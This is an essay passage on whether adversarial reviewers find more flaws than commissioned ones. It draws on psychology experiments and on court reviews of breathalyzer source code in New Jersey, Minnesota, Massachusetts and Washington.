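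The participants rated the credibility of the allegation from 0 to 100. The average was 20 for those working for the defense, 28 for the court and 27 for the victim's lawyer, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also listed the evidence that had influenced them most, which the researchers scored from −1 (all helpful to the defense) to +1 (all helpful to the victim's side). The averages were −0.88 for the defense's experts, −0.75 for the court's and −0.69 for the victim's. Only the difference between the defense's and the victim's experts was significant, and only just (p = 0.047). The researchers had originally wanted 206 participants, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the credibility ratings.

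Half of the participants also used a structured method meant to reduce bias. They entered each piece of evidence in a table, marked whether it fitted each of three explanations, and favored the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method made no significant difference to the ratings or to the choice of evidence. A reviewer who chooses which evidence to enter in the table can favor the client before applying the method.

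Experts' allegiance to the side that hired them may depend on how much room the evidence leaves for judgment. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarizes an experiment in which experts evaluated police interviews with children. Despite the headline, the researchers concluded that allegiance may be more likely when the evidence is *not* blatantly flawed. If the same is true of software, opposing experts should seldom disagree about a crash that anyone can reproduce and disagree much more about whether a badly written routine makes a machine's readings unreliable.

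### When partisans search harder

Scoring a file takes judgment but not much searching. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) studied searching directly by asking 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in the case of a man who had stabbed a friend during a fight and pleaded self-defense. The students bought facts about the case with points, and they expected to exchange any points they kept for money. Each new fact cost more than the last, much as the easy discoveries come first in a real investigation.

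Half of the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning a verdict for their client. The rest were neutral. They were told to help the judge reach a fair decision and had no financial stake in the verdict. The researchers also controlled what the students found, so that 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts favored the partisan's client or, for neutral students, one of the two parties.

| Share of facts favoring the student's side | Facts bought by partisans | Facts bought by neutral students |
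|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Partisans searched harder than neutral students only when the facts were going against them, buying 28% more facts. When the facts were balanced or favorable, partisans bought slightly fewer, though those differences could be due to chance. Lind and colleagues explain that a neutral investigator stops once confident of the answer, while a partisan with a weak case has to keep looking for something useful.

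A defense expert for a driver whose breath test came out over the limit starts with a plainly unfavorable fact, roughly as the students who searched hardest did. The maker of a machine with a good record is in the opposite position. On this evidence, opposing reviewers won't search equally hard, and a maker that is winning has little reason to look further.

The partisans also passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients, while the neutral students gave the judge nearly the same mix of facts as they had found. When two partisans opposed each other and the facts were evenly split, the judge received an even mix. But when the facts were split 25 to 75, the judge received a mix of about 36 to 64, because the partisan with the weaker case had found more facts and held back the unfavorable ones. This helps if an unlucky search has made one side look weaker than it is, but if the search was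 representative, it makes a strong case look weaker than it is.

When a partisan attorney was paired with a neutral one, about 60 percent of the evidence favored the partisan's side, even when the facts were balanced. A court that hears a defense expert and a government-appointed reviewer may get similarly skewed evidence, unless the government's reviewer is in fact partisan too.

Two opposing partisans together gave the judge 18 or 19 different facts on average, and two neutral students gave about 20, a difference small enough to be chance. This undermines the claim that opposing advocates uncover everything relevant, at least when anyone willing to pay can buy the same facts. Finding a software flaw also takes skill, which the experiment didn't require. The partisans had both a client and a financial stake in the verdict, so the results can't show which of the two made them search.

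When the decisive facts stay hidden, Shin's argument for hearing opposing parties depends on an arbitrator who draws the right conclusion from the parties' silence. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, tested this idea in the laboratory. Their decision makers did not reason as Shin's model requires. They were also more likely to divide the disputed sum equally under an adversarial procedure than under an inquisitorial one. An equal split is a poor decision when silence points clearly to one side. It is hard to know how this tendency would carry over to criminal courts, which can't divide a verdict equally between the parties.

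### Assigned and genuine dissenters

Many organizations want the benefits of an adversary without hiring one, so they tell an employee to act like one. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a group's preferred choice, whatever they believe themselves. Members of an in-house red team are in a similar position, since they may think the system they test is sound.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared groups with a person who truly disagreed to groups with one of three versions of a devil's advocate. The genuine dissenter improved the group's thinking more than any of the devil's advocates did. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019), in their review *Better Than Individuals?*, conclude that dissent makes people consider more possibilities even when the dissenter is wrong, but that role-played dissent is less effective.

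Other research on group decisions supports the value of real disagreement. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each member had different information, and a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. Groups whose members all favored the same wrong candidate at first hardly ever chose the best one. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even if nobody had favored the best candidate at first.

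Assigned critics can still help. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. This is consistent with Nemeth's result, because Nemeth compared assigned critics with people who sincerely disagreed, not with having no critic.

An assigned critic may also work best where people already disagree. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) describes an experiment in which groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options. Groups were less prone to put more money into a losing option when their members had started with different preferences and one of them also played devil's advocate. Perhaps the role gives people permission to voice doubts they already have.

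These studies all measure how dissent affects the people who hear it. None compares how many flaws a sincere skeptic finds in a program with how many an equally skilled colleague finds on assignment. A successful break-in shows that a system is vulnerable, whatever the attacker believed. Sincerity probably matters more before the break-in, when someone must decide whether to spend another week on an attack that keeps failing. It may matter again afterward, if colleagues can dismiss a report as someone playing a part.

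### Instructions and individual skill

Instructions can change results without changing anyone's beliefs or pay. In *Less is More*, telling developers to focus on security made them much more likely to find each vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no clear further improvement, so the gain seems to have come from knowing what to look for. The study tested only two vulnerabilities, so the size of the effect could be very different for other flaws, but any client can try such an instruction at little cost.

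Reviewers differ widely even when given the same instructions. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better. The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of them may have been more willing to report problems they were unsure about, which would raise both counts.

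These differences make it risky to draw conclusions from comparing one adversary with one auditor. If 30 people hired for the same job produce very different lists, two people hired for different jobs would probably disagree even if their motives had no effect. A fair test needs many reviewers on each side, and real disputes rarely have that many.

### How strong the evidence is

| Factor | Main evidence | Strength |
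|---|---|---|
| Payer | Duflo and colleagues: false reports of compliance fell by about 80% | Strong for the whole package, unknown for a change of payer alone |
| Motive | Lind and colleagues: partisans with unfavorable facts bought 28% more | Limited, from one small experiment with students |
| Role: side | Murrie and Boccaccini: opposing experts scored the same offenders differently | Good for judgments that leave room for discretion, though later results are mixed |
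| Role: assigned or genuine critic | Nemeth and colleagues: a genuine dissenter beat three kinds of devil's advocate | Moderate for group thinking, untested for finding software flaws |
| Instruction | *Less is More*: detection of one flaw rose from 3% to about 46% | Strong for the flaws tested, which were only two |
| Individual skill | Edmundson and colleagues: none of 30 reviewers found all seven vulnerabilities | Strong that reviewers differ, weak on how to pick good ones |

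The largest improvements came from changes that a client or regulator can make to a commissioned audit. There is much less evidence that an adversarial motive makes people search harder, and it comes mainly from a comparison of 16 partisan law students with 16 neutral ones, all looking at facts that went against their side.

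## What did the two sides find in New Jersey's breathalyzer code?

In 2007 two software firms reviewed the source code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing machine made by Draeger, for opposite sides of *State v. Chun*. Base One Technologies worked for twenty New Jersey drivers accused of driving while intoxicated, against whom the state wanted to use the machine's readings. SysTest Labs worked for Draeger. Both firms had a few months to study the code, so the case is about as close to a paired comparison as real disputes get. The comparison is imperfect because there was only one firm on each side, and because Draeger hired SysTest in the middle of the lawsuit, so SysTest, like Base One, had a client who wanted to win.

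### How the machine arrives at a number

The Alcotest measures the alcohol in each breath twice, as Hoens explained in the court's opinion. It passes infrared energy through the breath and calculates the alcohol from how much energy the breath absorbs. It also draws a small part of the same breath into a fuel cell and measures the electric current produced when the alcohol reacts there. It then calculates the driver's blood alcohol on the assumption that blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as an equal volume of breath.

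A driver normally gives two samples, which produce four readings. If the four agree closely enough, the machine takes the lowest and drops the third decimal place, so 0.089 becomes 0.08. If they don't agree, it prompts for a third sample. Before the driver blows, the machine tests itself on vapor with a known concentration of 0.10, and it stops if it reads below 0.095 or above 0.105.

Driving with 0.08% alcohol in the blood is an offense in New Jersey, whether or not the driver seems drunk. When the court ruled, a first offender lost their license for three months at 0.08 and for at least seven months at 0.10. The machine drops the third decimal place, reporting 0.079 as 0.07 and 0.080 as 0.08, so an error of 0.001 can move a reading across either threshold.

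### How the defendants got the code

The state supreme court appointed a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, as special master to hear evidence about the machine. NJ Criminal Law's *Judge releases findings regarding Alcotest DWI machine* (2007) reports that in February 2006 King ordered the state to give defendants information about the source code and lend their lawyers three machines. But the code belonged to Draeger, which refused to disclose it under any circumstances and declined King's invitation to join the case.

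King concluded that he could hold this refusal against the machine, but after four months of hearings he found the machine reliable, based on black-box tests with samples of known strength. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, shrewd readers assume the worst of a manufacturer that withholds information. King had other evidence, and Draeger's refusal did the company no visible harm.

Draeger asked to join the case only after King's favorable report. The court then gave the defendants the chance to examine the code. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Chun* (2007) called for a single independent firm to report within 90 days, at the defendants' expense, on whether the software reliably analyzed, recorded and reported breath tests. The two sides couldn't agree on a firm, and King told the court that he wasn't well equipped to pick one, so the court let each side hire its own.

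### Nineteen thousand potential errors

Base One finished its report in August 2007. The best-known account of it is *Summary of the Software House Findings for the Source Code* by Evan Levow, who represented several of the defendants and wrote to persuade. By his account, Base One found 19,400 potential errors and wanted police to stop using the Alcotest until someone had reviewed the software against proper development standards. Lint, an old static-analysis tool, flagged three of every five lines of C code.

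In court, the defendants' expert also alleged thousands of errors. The expert criticized the code's outdated style, its lack of a recognizable design standard and its heavy use of global variables, which many parts of a program can change. Draeger and the state replied that most of these were matters of programming taste. The court agreed and found no evidence that the alleged errors were more than stylistic or theoretical.

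A count of Lint warnings is weak evidence that a program gives wrong answers. When Schneier on Security's *Software Problems with a Breath Alcohol Detector* repeated parts of Levow's summary in 2009, one reader objected that Lint is notorious for false positives and that almost any large program would produce a similar number of warnings. In *Code Quality in Critical Systems* (2009), Dale Peterson, who had audited code professionally, took the criticism of the code more seriously. He considered inconsistent style a very good sign that an audit will find real problems, and he disagreed with an expert in the case who thought Lint was a tool for developers and not for reviewers. Both views seem right. Warnings are useful for deciding where to look, but someone still has to show that a flagged line can change a reading.

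The 19,400 errors Base One reported were only *potential* errors, and nobody ruled on them one by one. It would therefore be too harsh to count each as a finding, which would put Base One's precision close to zero. But a judge who can't read code has little use for a list that long.

Some of the specific complaints also look weaker on inspection. Levow wrote that the final infrared result could take only eight values. Eight values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5% would be about 0.07 apart, and a machine that coarse could hardly pass its calibration, which uses vapor at 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. Presumably the complaint was about an intermediate step. Levow also objected that an airflow error had to occur 32 times in a row before the machine reported it. If the machine measures airflow every 8.192 milliseconds, as it does the infrared signal, 32 errors take about a quarter of a second, and ignoring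 shorter glitches may be sensible. However, the machine would also not report 31 errors, one good reading and another 31 errors, and only testing could show whether that ever happens.

The criticism of the code's style had one practical effect. King had recommended that both Draeger and certain police coordinators be able to change the software. The court, citing the defendants' criticism, allowed only Draeger to change it.

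### The averaging method

Base One also objected to the way the machine combines successive infrared readings of one breath. It averages the first two, then averages that result with the third reading, and so on. Take four made-up readings of 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09:

(0.06 + 0.07) ÷ 2 = 0.065

(0.065 + 0.08) ÷ 2 = 0.0725

(0.0725 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.08125

The true mean is 0.075. The machine's method gives a higher figure because the last reading counts for half the result, the third for a quarter, and the first two for an eighth each.

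Levow wrote that the method gives the first reading more weight than later ones, but several readers of Schneier on Security noticed that it gives later readings more weight. A defendant would also have little reason to complain about extra weight on the first reading, which would lower the result because the concentration of alcohol rises as a person breathes out.

The defendants argued in court that the method inflated results, and they were right that it raises them. Hoens accepted that the method isn't a true average but held that it makes the measurement more accurate, because the end of a breath contains the deepest air from the lungs, which best reflects the alcohol in the blood. The example above also exaggerates the effect. The machine accepts a breath only once the readings level off, changing by no more than 1% in a quarter of a second, so the last few readings should be nearly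 equal.

Base One correctly noticed that the comments in the code called for an average but the code computed something else. Peterson thought one more comment could have made clear which was intended. Reading the code can't settle whether the machine should favor the end of the breath, because that depends on how lungs work.

### The disabled error detection

Base One had more success with its finding that Draeger had switched off a safety feature that shuts the machine down when the processor tries to carry out an invalid instruction. All sides agreed that New Jersey's version of the software should have the feature, and by the time of the ruling Draeger had already restored it for other jurisdictions because of the case.

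The experts disagreed about what would happen without the feature. The defendants' expert suggested that the machine might print a wrong result but couldn't explain how, even in theory. Otherwise, the experts expected the machine to get stuck in an endless loop and stop responding. The defect Base One had found was confirmed, and the state was ordered to have the feature restored. However, the court found no reason to doubt earlier results.

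### The adjustment that both firms missed

Fuel cells react more slowly as they age. The same amount of alcohol still produces the same total current, but over a longer time. The Alcotest stops measuring before the current has died away, so an old fuel cell gives readings that are too low.

Draeger's software included a correction for this. If the machine's test on vapor of known strength shows that the fuel cell has aged, the program raises the driver's fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between the infrared and fuel-cell readings. For example, if the infrared reading is 0.085 and the fuel-cell reading is 0.079, the gap is 0.006, so the program can add up to 0.0015 and raise the fuel-cell reading to 0.0805. If that is the driver's lowest reading, the reported result changes from 0.07 to 0.08.

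Neither side's experts noticed this code. The court learned of it from Brian Shaffer, the Draeger programmer responsible for the software, near the end of his testimony. Base One missed an instruction that pushed readings up, even though it had full access to the code and an obvious motive to look for anything with that effect.

Hoens held that the adjustment was sound, since it only partly makes up for a known loss. The machine measured known samples correctly, and in many tests the fuel-cell reading was the higher of the two, which would be surprising if the program were raising it to match the infrared reading. But the court ordered the state to recalibrate the machines every six months instead of every year, so that aging fuel cells would be replaced sooner.

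The adjustment undermined one of Draeger's selling points. The company had described the two measurements as completely independent, so that each could serve as a check on the other. In *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test*, Denbeaux, Kahl and colleagues argued that the measurements are highly interdependent. The adjustment can reduce a 0.008 difference between them to 0.006, which makes the check somewhat less strict. The court accepted that this weakened Draeger's marketing claims but not that the machine was unreliable.

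Hoens was also confident that the review had revealed the code's errors. That confidence seems too strong, because the two firms had missed a feature that affects the reported number and might have missed others that no programmer mentioned.

### The buffer overflow

Draeger's expert, Bruce Geller, found the one flaw that could produce a wrong report. The program sets aside space for only four readings when it calculates the final result, but a driver who gives three samples produces six. The program corrupts the second fuel-cell reading, though the third remains intact in another part of the memory. If the second fuel-cell reading is the lowest acceptable one, the machine reports the next lowest instead.

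Here is an invented case:

| Sample | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.120 | 0.121 |
| Second | 0.085 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.084 | 0.083 |

The first two samples disagree, so the machine requires a third. The second and third agree, and their lowest reading is 0.079, so the machine should report 0.07. But a programming mistake leaves out the second fuel-cell reading, so the lowest becomes 0.083 and the machine reports 0.08, which puts the driver over the limit.

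Shaffer admitted introducing the error. The printout still showed all six readings correctly, so the right result could be calculated by hand. The court ordered the state to recalculate every three-sample report, using a worksheet based on Shaffer's formula, and to have Draeger fix the software.

The error would have given few drivers a wrong result. Hoens estimated, from experience in the town that first used the machine, that as many as 5% of drivers would ordinarily need a third sample. Among those, the error mattered only when the second fuel-cell reading was the lowest acceptable one and the next lowest differed from it in the second decimal place.

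The overflow isn't among the twelve findings that Levow listed for Base One. Levow also claimed that SysTest had looked only for malicious code, which is hard to reconcile with Draeger's expert finding an ordinary programming mistake.

Geller, the maker's expert, volunteered the flaw knowing that the defendants' experts had the same code and might expose it themselves, so staying silent was risky. The flaw was also easy to admit because a worksheet could correct it. This fits the earlier argument that the prospect of an adversarial review can make a commissioned reviewer more candid, though Geller may simply have been honest.

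| Issue | Who brought it to light | What the court held | Could it cause a wrong report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of alleged errors | Base One | Stylistic or theoretical | No evidence that they could |
| Averaging method | Base One | Sound | No |
| Disabled error detection | Base One | Draeger must restore it | No |
| Fuel-cell adjustment | Draeger's programmer | Sound, with more frequent calibration | No |
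| Buffer overflow | Draeger's expert | Draeger must fix it, and the state must recalculate | Yes |

A change that probably affected more drivers came from King's first report, written before either firm had seen the code. The state had doubled the amount by which a driver's readings could differ, and King recommended a narrower range. The court required every reading to be within 0.005 or 5% of the average, whichever is greater. In one of Hoens's examples, readings of 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084 average 0.086, so the acceptable range is 0.081 to 0.091, and the 0.080 reading makes the whole report inadmissible. This rule applied to all ordinary two-sample tests. The wide range had also hidden the overflow, because fewer drivers had to give a third sample.

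### What happened after the ruling

Five years later, the overflow was still in the machines. Draeger had written a corrected version of the software, but the state argued that installing it would make the statewide database of test results unusable. The defendants asked the court to declare the Alcotest unfit for use. In *State of New Jersey v. Jane H. Chun* (2013), the New Jersey Supreme Court sided with the state and let it keep the old software as long as it continued to use the worksheets. Draeger had said it would stop servicing the machine after 2016 anyway. The value of finding the overflow therefore depended on officials filling in the worksheets correctly.

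A more damaging problem involved the machines' calibration, not their code. To calibrate an Alcotest, a police coordinator heats alcohol solutions to within 0.2 degrees of 34°C and checks the temperature with a thermometer traceable to national standards. In 2016 an indictment accused a coordinator, Marc Dennis, of skipping the check and falsely certifying that he had done it. Machines Dennis had calibrated had tested 20,667 people.

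The state argued that the thermometer was redundant because Draeger's own probes also measured the temperature. In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court disagreed and ruled that results from any machine calibrated without the thermometer were inadmissible. It also vacated the conviction of Cassidy, who had pleaded guilty based on an Alcotest reading and had since died. In 2022 the court ordered further hearings in another case to determine which counties Dennis's conduct had affected.

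Cassidy didn't have to prove that her own reading was wrong, whereas the complaints about programming style in *Chun* failed for lack of evidence that the style caused wrong readings. The state had the burden of showing reliability in both cases. The outcomes may have differed because in *Chun* the state could answer doubts about the code by pointing to tests on samples of known strength. Without an accurate temperature, nobody knows the strength of the sample, so the missing thermometer undermined those tests. Neither Base One nor SysTest could have found this problem by reading the program, whatever their motives.

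### Forcing a review and making the discovery

Judged only by the defects it found, the adversary did badly. The expert for Draeger, the breathalyzer's maker, found the only consequential defect.

But without the defendants there would probably have been no reports to choose from. A New Jersey court had accepted an earlier version of the Alcotest's software in 2003, and King found the machine reliable in early 2007, both without an outside review of the code. Draeger's expert examined the code because the supreme court had let the defendants examine it. Shaffer disclosed the fuel-cell adjustment while testifying in hearings held because the two firms' reports disagreed.

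Other outsiders had little chance to examine the machine. Denbeaux and colleagues report that the state's contract with Draeger prohibited reverse engineering. When the chemist Nicholas Snow tried to buy an Alcotest for a university laboratory in 2008, Draeger refused and said the state's approval would make no difference. Yet Draeger used the review it had resisted to promote the Alcotest. A reader of Schneier on Security found a Draeger web page that described it as the only such machine with code that independent third parties had reviewed and a supreme court had approved.

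The defendants deserve credit for forcing the review, but that doesn't show that reviewers with their motives are better at finding flaws. The state could have demanded an independent code review before it bought the machines but didn't, and such a review might have found the overflow without a lawsuit.

New Jersey later came close to testing what happens without a determined adversary. When the state replaced the old machines with the Alcotest 9510, it asked the New Jersey Supreme Court to rule on the new model's reliability. In *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham* (2023), the court appointed another special master and paused prosecutions that relied only on the 9510.

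Cunningham, the one defendant whose case the court took up, asked the state to pay for her experts, since the ruling would affect drivers everywhere. The special master agreed, but the supreme court overturned that decision after the state objected that paying would give it a say in the defense's strategy. Cunningham didn't qualify for help from the public defender's office. After two more years of motions, the court agreed only to make the state pay for daily transcripts, and she withdrew her challenge.

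The justices considered hiring experts themselves or going ahead without a named defendant, but decided neither was workable. In December 2025 they dismissed the case and let the prosecutions resume, without ruling on whether the 9510 is reliable (New Jersey Supreme Court, *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters*, 2025). Individual drivers can still challenge the device, but those who don't qualify for public help will have to pay for their own experts.

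## What did breathalyzer reviews in other states find?

The New Jersey case involved only one machine and one firm on each side, so its result might have been a fluke. Experts for drivers in Minnesota, Massachusetts and Washington also got access to breathalyzer code, and judges in Minnesota and Massachusetts heard the state's experts respond.

### Minnesota: the drivers' own firm approved the machine

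Minnesota's police used the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, an infrared device made by CMI of Kentucky. In 2006 a driver named Dale Underdahl asked for its source code. The state fought the request up to its supreme court and lost. Asking for the code then became a standard defense tactic, and judges granted such requests in more than 4,200 cases. The supreme court assigned the challenges to a single judge, Jerome Abrams, who heard both sides' experts in December 2010. *In Re* (Anderson, 2012), the supreme court opinion that upheld Abrams's rulings, describes the experts' evidence.

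The drivers hired Computer Forensic Services (CFS) to analyze the code, which ran to more than 1,113 pages. Karl Schubert, a contractor on its team, testified that he had read the code line by line. CFS concluded that Minnesota's machines gave valid measurements and worked as designed.

Clients who wanted to discredit the machine had paid for this report, so the side that hires a reviewer doesn't always determine the conclusion. Abrams found that the report cast "a large shadow over the hearing."

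The drivers continued with other experts, including Schubert, whom they now retained directly. He testified that a reading of 0.08 was unreliable unless the machine also reported a margin of error, which he put at 10%. The state then called Matthew Willis, a vice president of CFS, who disagreed. The two had worked on the same review, so differences in access can't explain their disagreement. But the drivers may have retained Schubert because he was already critical, so it isn't clear that working for them changed his mind.

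Another of the drivers' experts, Timothy Black, had traveled to Kentucky to see the code. He spent 6.5 hours on it, including time reviewing his notes and planning what to study next. Reading all of it would have allowed 21 seconds per page, so Black concentrated on areas where he suspected problems and then ran experiments on the machine. He reported that its self-tests would not detect an unplugged heater or a drifting voltage. Its radio interference detector reacted to business radios but not, he said, to cell phones.

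The state's expert, Stephen Nuspl, had also gone to Kentucky to read the code. He considered the missing self-tests unimportant because an operator watches the machine, and he thought police could prevent phone interference by keeping phones out of the room. Abrams sided with Nuspl. Black had documented few of his experiments, and Abrams compared his video recording to a home movie. Another defense witness, Mary Catherine McMurray, said that phones had produced positive readings from sober people in her own tests. Abrams found no documentation for those tests either, and thought she was biased against the machine and unqualified to assess its code.

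The one flaw that survived concerned how much breath the machine required, which was normally at least 1.1 liters. Patrick Pulju, who maintained the machines, testified for the drivers that one version of the software raised the requirement to about 1.8 liters when someone blew very hard. If a driver gave less than the required amount, the machine reported a "deficient sample." Minnesota treated a failure to give two adequate samples as a refusal, so even a sober driver could lose their license for a year.

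The state's witnesses said this happened only when a person blew "exorbitantly hard." Abrams still excluded deficient-sample reports from that version of the software unless other evidence, such as an officer's observations, showed that the software hadn't caused the result.

Scientists at the state's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension suspected this flaw before the drivers' lawyers got a court to act on it. They had been emailing CMI about the machine since 2006, worried that a software change was stopping people from completing the test. Schubert's criticism of the code pointed to the same problem, as did the experience of people who used the machine every day.

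Three justices dissented from part of the decision. After finding the numerical results reliable, Abrams had barred drivers from using the alleged code defects to contest those results at their own trials. Justice Page argued that a generally reliable machine can still be wrong in a particular case. Nobody disputed that a phone close enough to the machine could disturb a reading, so a defendant who claimed that an officer had left one nearby would want to explain why that mattered. Page also feared that an officer could testify that a driver hadn't blown hard, and the driver would have only their own word in response.

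The majority replied that drivers could still call experts on the effects of radio interference and on the hard-blowing flaw, but couldn't argue that the code failed to detect phones. That mostly answers Page's worry about deficient samples. It is less convincing on numerical results, because an officer's carelessness with a phone matters more if the machine has no safeguard.

### Massachusetts: ten thousand alerts and a one-in-a-million risk

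Massachusetts first reviewed the Alcotest 7110, the model reviewed in New Jersey. Kirk Camblin and 61 other defendants asked to exclude its results, but a trial judge refused to hold a hearing on the machine's reliability. The state's highest court ordered one in *Commonwealth v. Camblin* (Botsford, 2015).

One of Camblin's experts had scanned the code with a standard analysis tool and reported more than 7,000 errors and 3,000 warnings. After the hearing, the judge found only minor flaws and put the chance of a falsely high reading at about one in a million. Camblin then relied less on the code and argued mainly that the machine couldn't distinguish the alcohol in drinks from other chemicals. Gaziano (2017), in *Commonwealth v. Camblin*, rejected that argument too and upheld the use of the machine.

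Defense challenges based on long lists of warnings from a scanning tool had now failed in two states, because neither defense showed that anything the tool flagged could change a reading often enough to matter.

### Massachusetts again: two reviewers of the Alcotest 9510

The Massachusetts challenge to the next model, the Alcotest 9510, was much better funded. It combined more than 500 cases, with thousands more pending the outcome. By the time District Court Judge Robert Brennan ruled in February 2017, he had approved $351,597 in public money for the defense, and one of the state's experts had received $125,000. His ruling, *Commonwealth v. Ananias*, compares the two sides' code reviews issue by issue.

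Evan Kovanis, of the litigation consultancy Zeidman Consulting, reviewed the code for the defendants. Andrew McKenna, of the security company Security Innovations, reviewed it for the state. They noticed many of the same things:

- In several places, the program called on a function without checking whether it had worked. Both reviewers were concerned until a Draeger programmer, Soenke Fischer, explained that a separate check runs constantly in the background and stops the machine if it detects an error.
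- One line told the program that the machine had no fuel cell. That worried McKenna too, until Fischer explained that each jurisdiction loads a configuration file before using the machine, and the Massachusetts file switches the fuel cell on.
- Some variables had no starting value. McKenna found several of these but rated them low in severity, because the program overwrites them after about eight milliseconds, long before anyone blows. Others on Kovanis's list were false alarms. The program had set their values a few lines earlier, and Kovanis admitted under cross-examination that he had missed it.

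Working for opposite sides seems to have had little effect on what problems the two reviewers noticed, and they differed mainly over whether those problems mattered. McKenna thought the program sometimes misbehaved and would have written parts of it differently, but he concluded that the readings were reliable, while Kovanis did not. Brennan found Kovanis credible and informative but agreed with McKenna.

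The fuel-cell setting also shows that a reviewer can have the full source code and still lack essential information. Without the configuration file, a careful reader would conclude that the machine ignored one of its two sensors. Both the state's reviewer and the defendants' reviewer needed the maker's programmer to correct this mistake.

The defendants also wanted to test the machine while it was running. They won that right on appeal, and a judge ordered the state to lend them two machines. They hired an expert with public money but never called the expert to testify or submitted the report. The tests may have found nothing that helped the defense, though lawyers can have other reasons for not calling a witness. A neutral reviewer would have had less reason to withhold the results.

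### The wrong setting in every machine inspected

The defendants had more success with the machine's past results. If the 9510's infrared and fuel-cell readings differ by more than a set amount, the machine should stop without reporting a result, because another chemical may have affected the reading. In a database of 93,000 tests, the defendants found 15 in which the machine had reported a result even though the difference was over the limit.

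Draeger sets this limit before it delivers each machine. In Massachusetts it should have been 38 micrograms per liter of breath, or a difference of about 0.008 in blood alcohol. Investigators inspected two of the machines that had produced the 15 results and found the limit set at 60, or about 0.013. The state then recalled all of its roughly 350 machines for inspection. By the time Draeger's Brian Shaffer testified, inspectors had checked 90 of them and every one had the wrong setting. Some limits were too loose and others too tight. Draeger blamed errors by its own programmers.

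Brennan called the situation "mystifying and disturbing" but did not exclude the results. The setting affects only how readily the machine detects contamination, not the number it reports. Still, the fault was confirmed in all 90 machines. The program compared the two readings correctly but used the wrong limit, so neither code reviewer could have found the fault by reading the code, and someone had to examine the output of real machines.

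### The laboratory behind the machines

The state police's Office of Alcohol Testing calibrated every breathalyzer in Massachusetts. Janine Arvizu, a laboratory auditor, assessed the office for the defendants by reading its documents, without visiting. Brennan had reasons to be wary of her, because she had made the same criticisms in more than 150 cases, all for defendants, and she tacitly acknowledged that she had never audited a laboratory that fully satisfied her.

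Brennan rejected several of her complaints but accepted the most important one, that the laboratory had no written procedure for calibrating the 9510 until September 2014. Before then, staff filled in checkbox worksheets and learned details such as the permitted tolerance by word of mouth. He excluded results from machines last certified between June 2012 and September 14, 2014, unless prosecutors could show that a particular machine had been properly calibrated.

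A complaint from someone who criticizes every laboratory is weak evidence that this one is bad. But anyone could check whether a written procedure existed, and the laboratory's technical leader, Melissa O'Meara, agreed that it hadn't. An adversarial reviewer with low precision can still be useful if an adjudicator can easily check the findings.

A reviewer with no adversarial motive could have found this problem. The laboratory was not accredited, and an accrediting body would presumably have asked to see its written procedures. O'Meara had been working toward accreditation and introducing procedures since 2012.

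Prosecutors then went to court to defend individual machines. *MA Breath Test Litigation, OAT, and Steps Forward* (Bernard, O'Sullivan and Rall, 2023) reports that the defense lawyer Thomas Workman discovered in August 2017 that the laboratory had withheld about 432 worksheets recording failed calibrations. Brennan had ordered the laboratory to hand over all its worksheets before the hearing. Prosecutors hadn't known about the withheld ones either.

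Silvia (2023), in *Breath Test Litigation Update*, writes that the laboratory had produced nearly 2,000 worksheets showing passes and very few showing failures. Adding the 432 missing worksheets that showed failures raises the share of failures to about 18%. The defendants, the prosecutors and the judge had therefore all relied on records that made failures look rare. The figure doesn't show that 18% of drivers got a wrong result, since a laboratory may fix a machine that fails before sending it back.

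According to Silvia, who had been one of the prosecution's lead lawyers in the litigation, the two sides agreed that the laboratory had withheld the worksheets intentionally, and the state agreed to pay for notices to more than 27,000 defendants. Brennan extended the period of excluded results to run from June 2011 to April 2019, with exceptions for homicides and some other serious cases. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that anyone convicted with a test from a machine certified in that period was entitled to a presumption of egregious government misconduct. To overturn a guilty plea, defendants still had to show a reasonable probability that they wouldn't have pleaded guilty if they had known about the misconduct.

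Motive probably mattered more here than in the code review. An auditor who believed the laboratory's claim that the file was complete would have finished in February 2017. Defense lawyers still had clients whose cases depended on particular machines, so they had a reason to keep asking for records.

The state made some of this scrutiny routine in a 2022 settlement. Under it, prosecutors and defense lawyers serve together on a working group that comments on the laboratory's notices about possible faults. The settlement also created an ombudsman for disclosure and provided for a video recording of a calibration with both sides present.

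### Washington: a review that stayed preliminary

Washington's police also use the Alcotest 9510. Two programmers, Falcon Momot and Robert Walker, examined its code for defense lawyers under a court's protective order. In a preliminary report, which the technology news site ZDNet described in 2018, they argued that the machine could give inaccurate results in some conditions. One concern was that warmer breath carries more alcohol, and Washington had chosen not to install a breath temperature sensor. After the report circulated among defense lawyers, Draeger sent the pair a cease-and-desist letter accusing them of violating the protective order.

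No judge seems to have tested these claims as Brennan tested Kovanis's, so they should not be counted as either confirmed defects or false alarms. In Massachusetts, two apparently serious problems disappeared when a Draeger programmer explained them, and the same might have happened here. The protective order allowed the code review, but it also gave Draeger grounds to object when the findings reached people outside the case.

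### Washington: rounding and truncating

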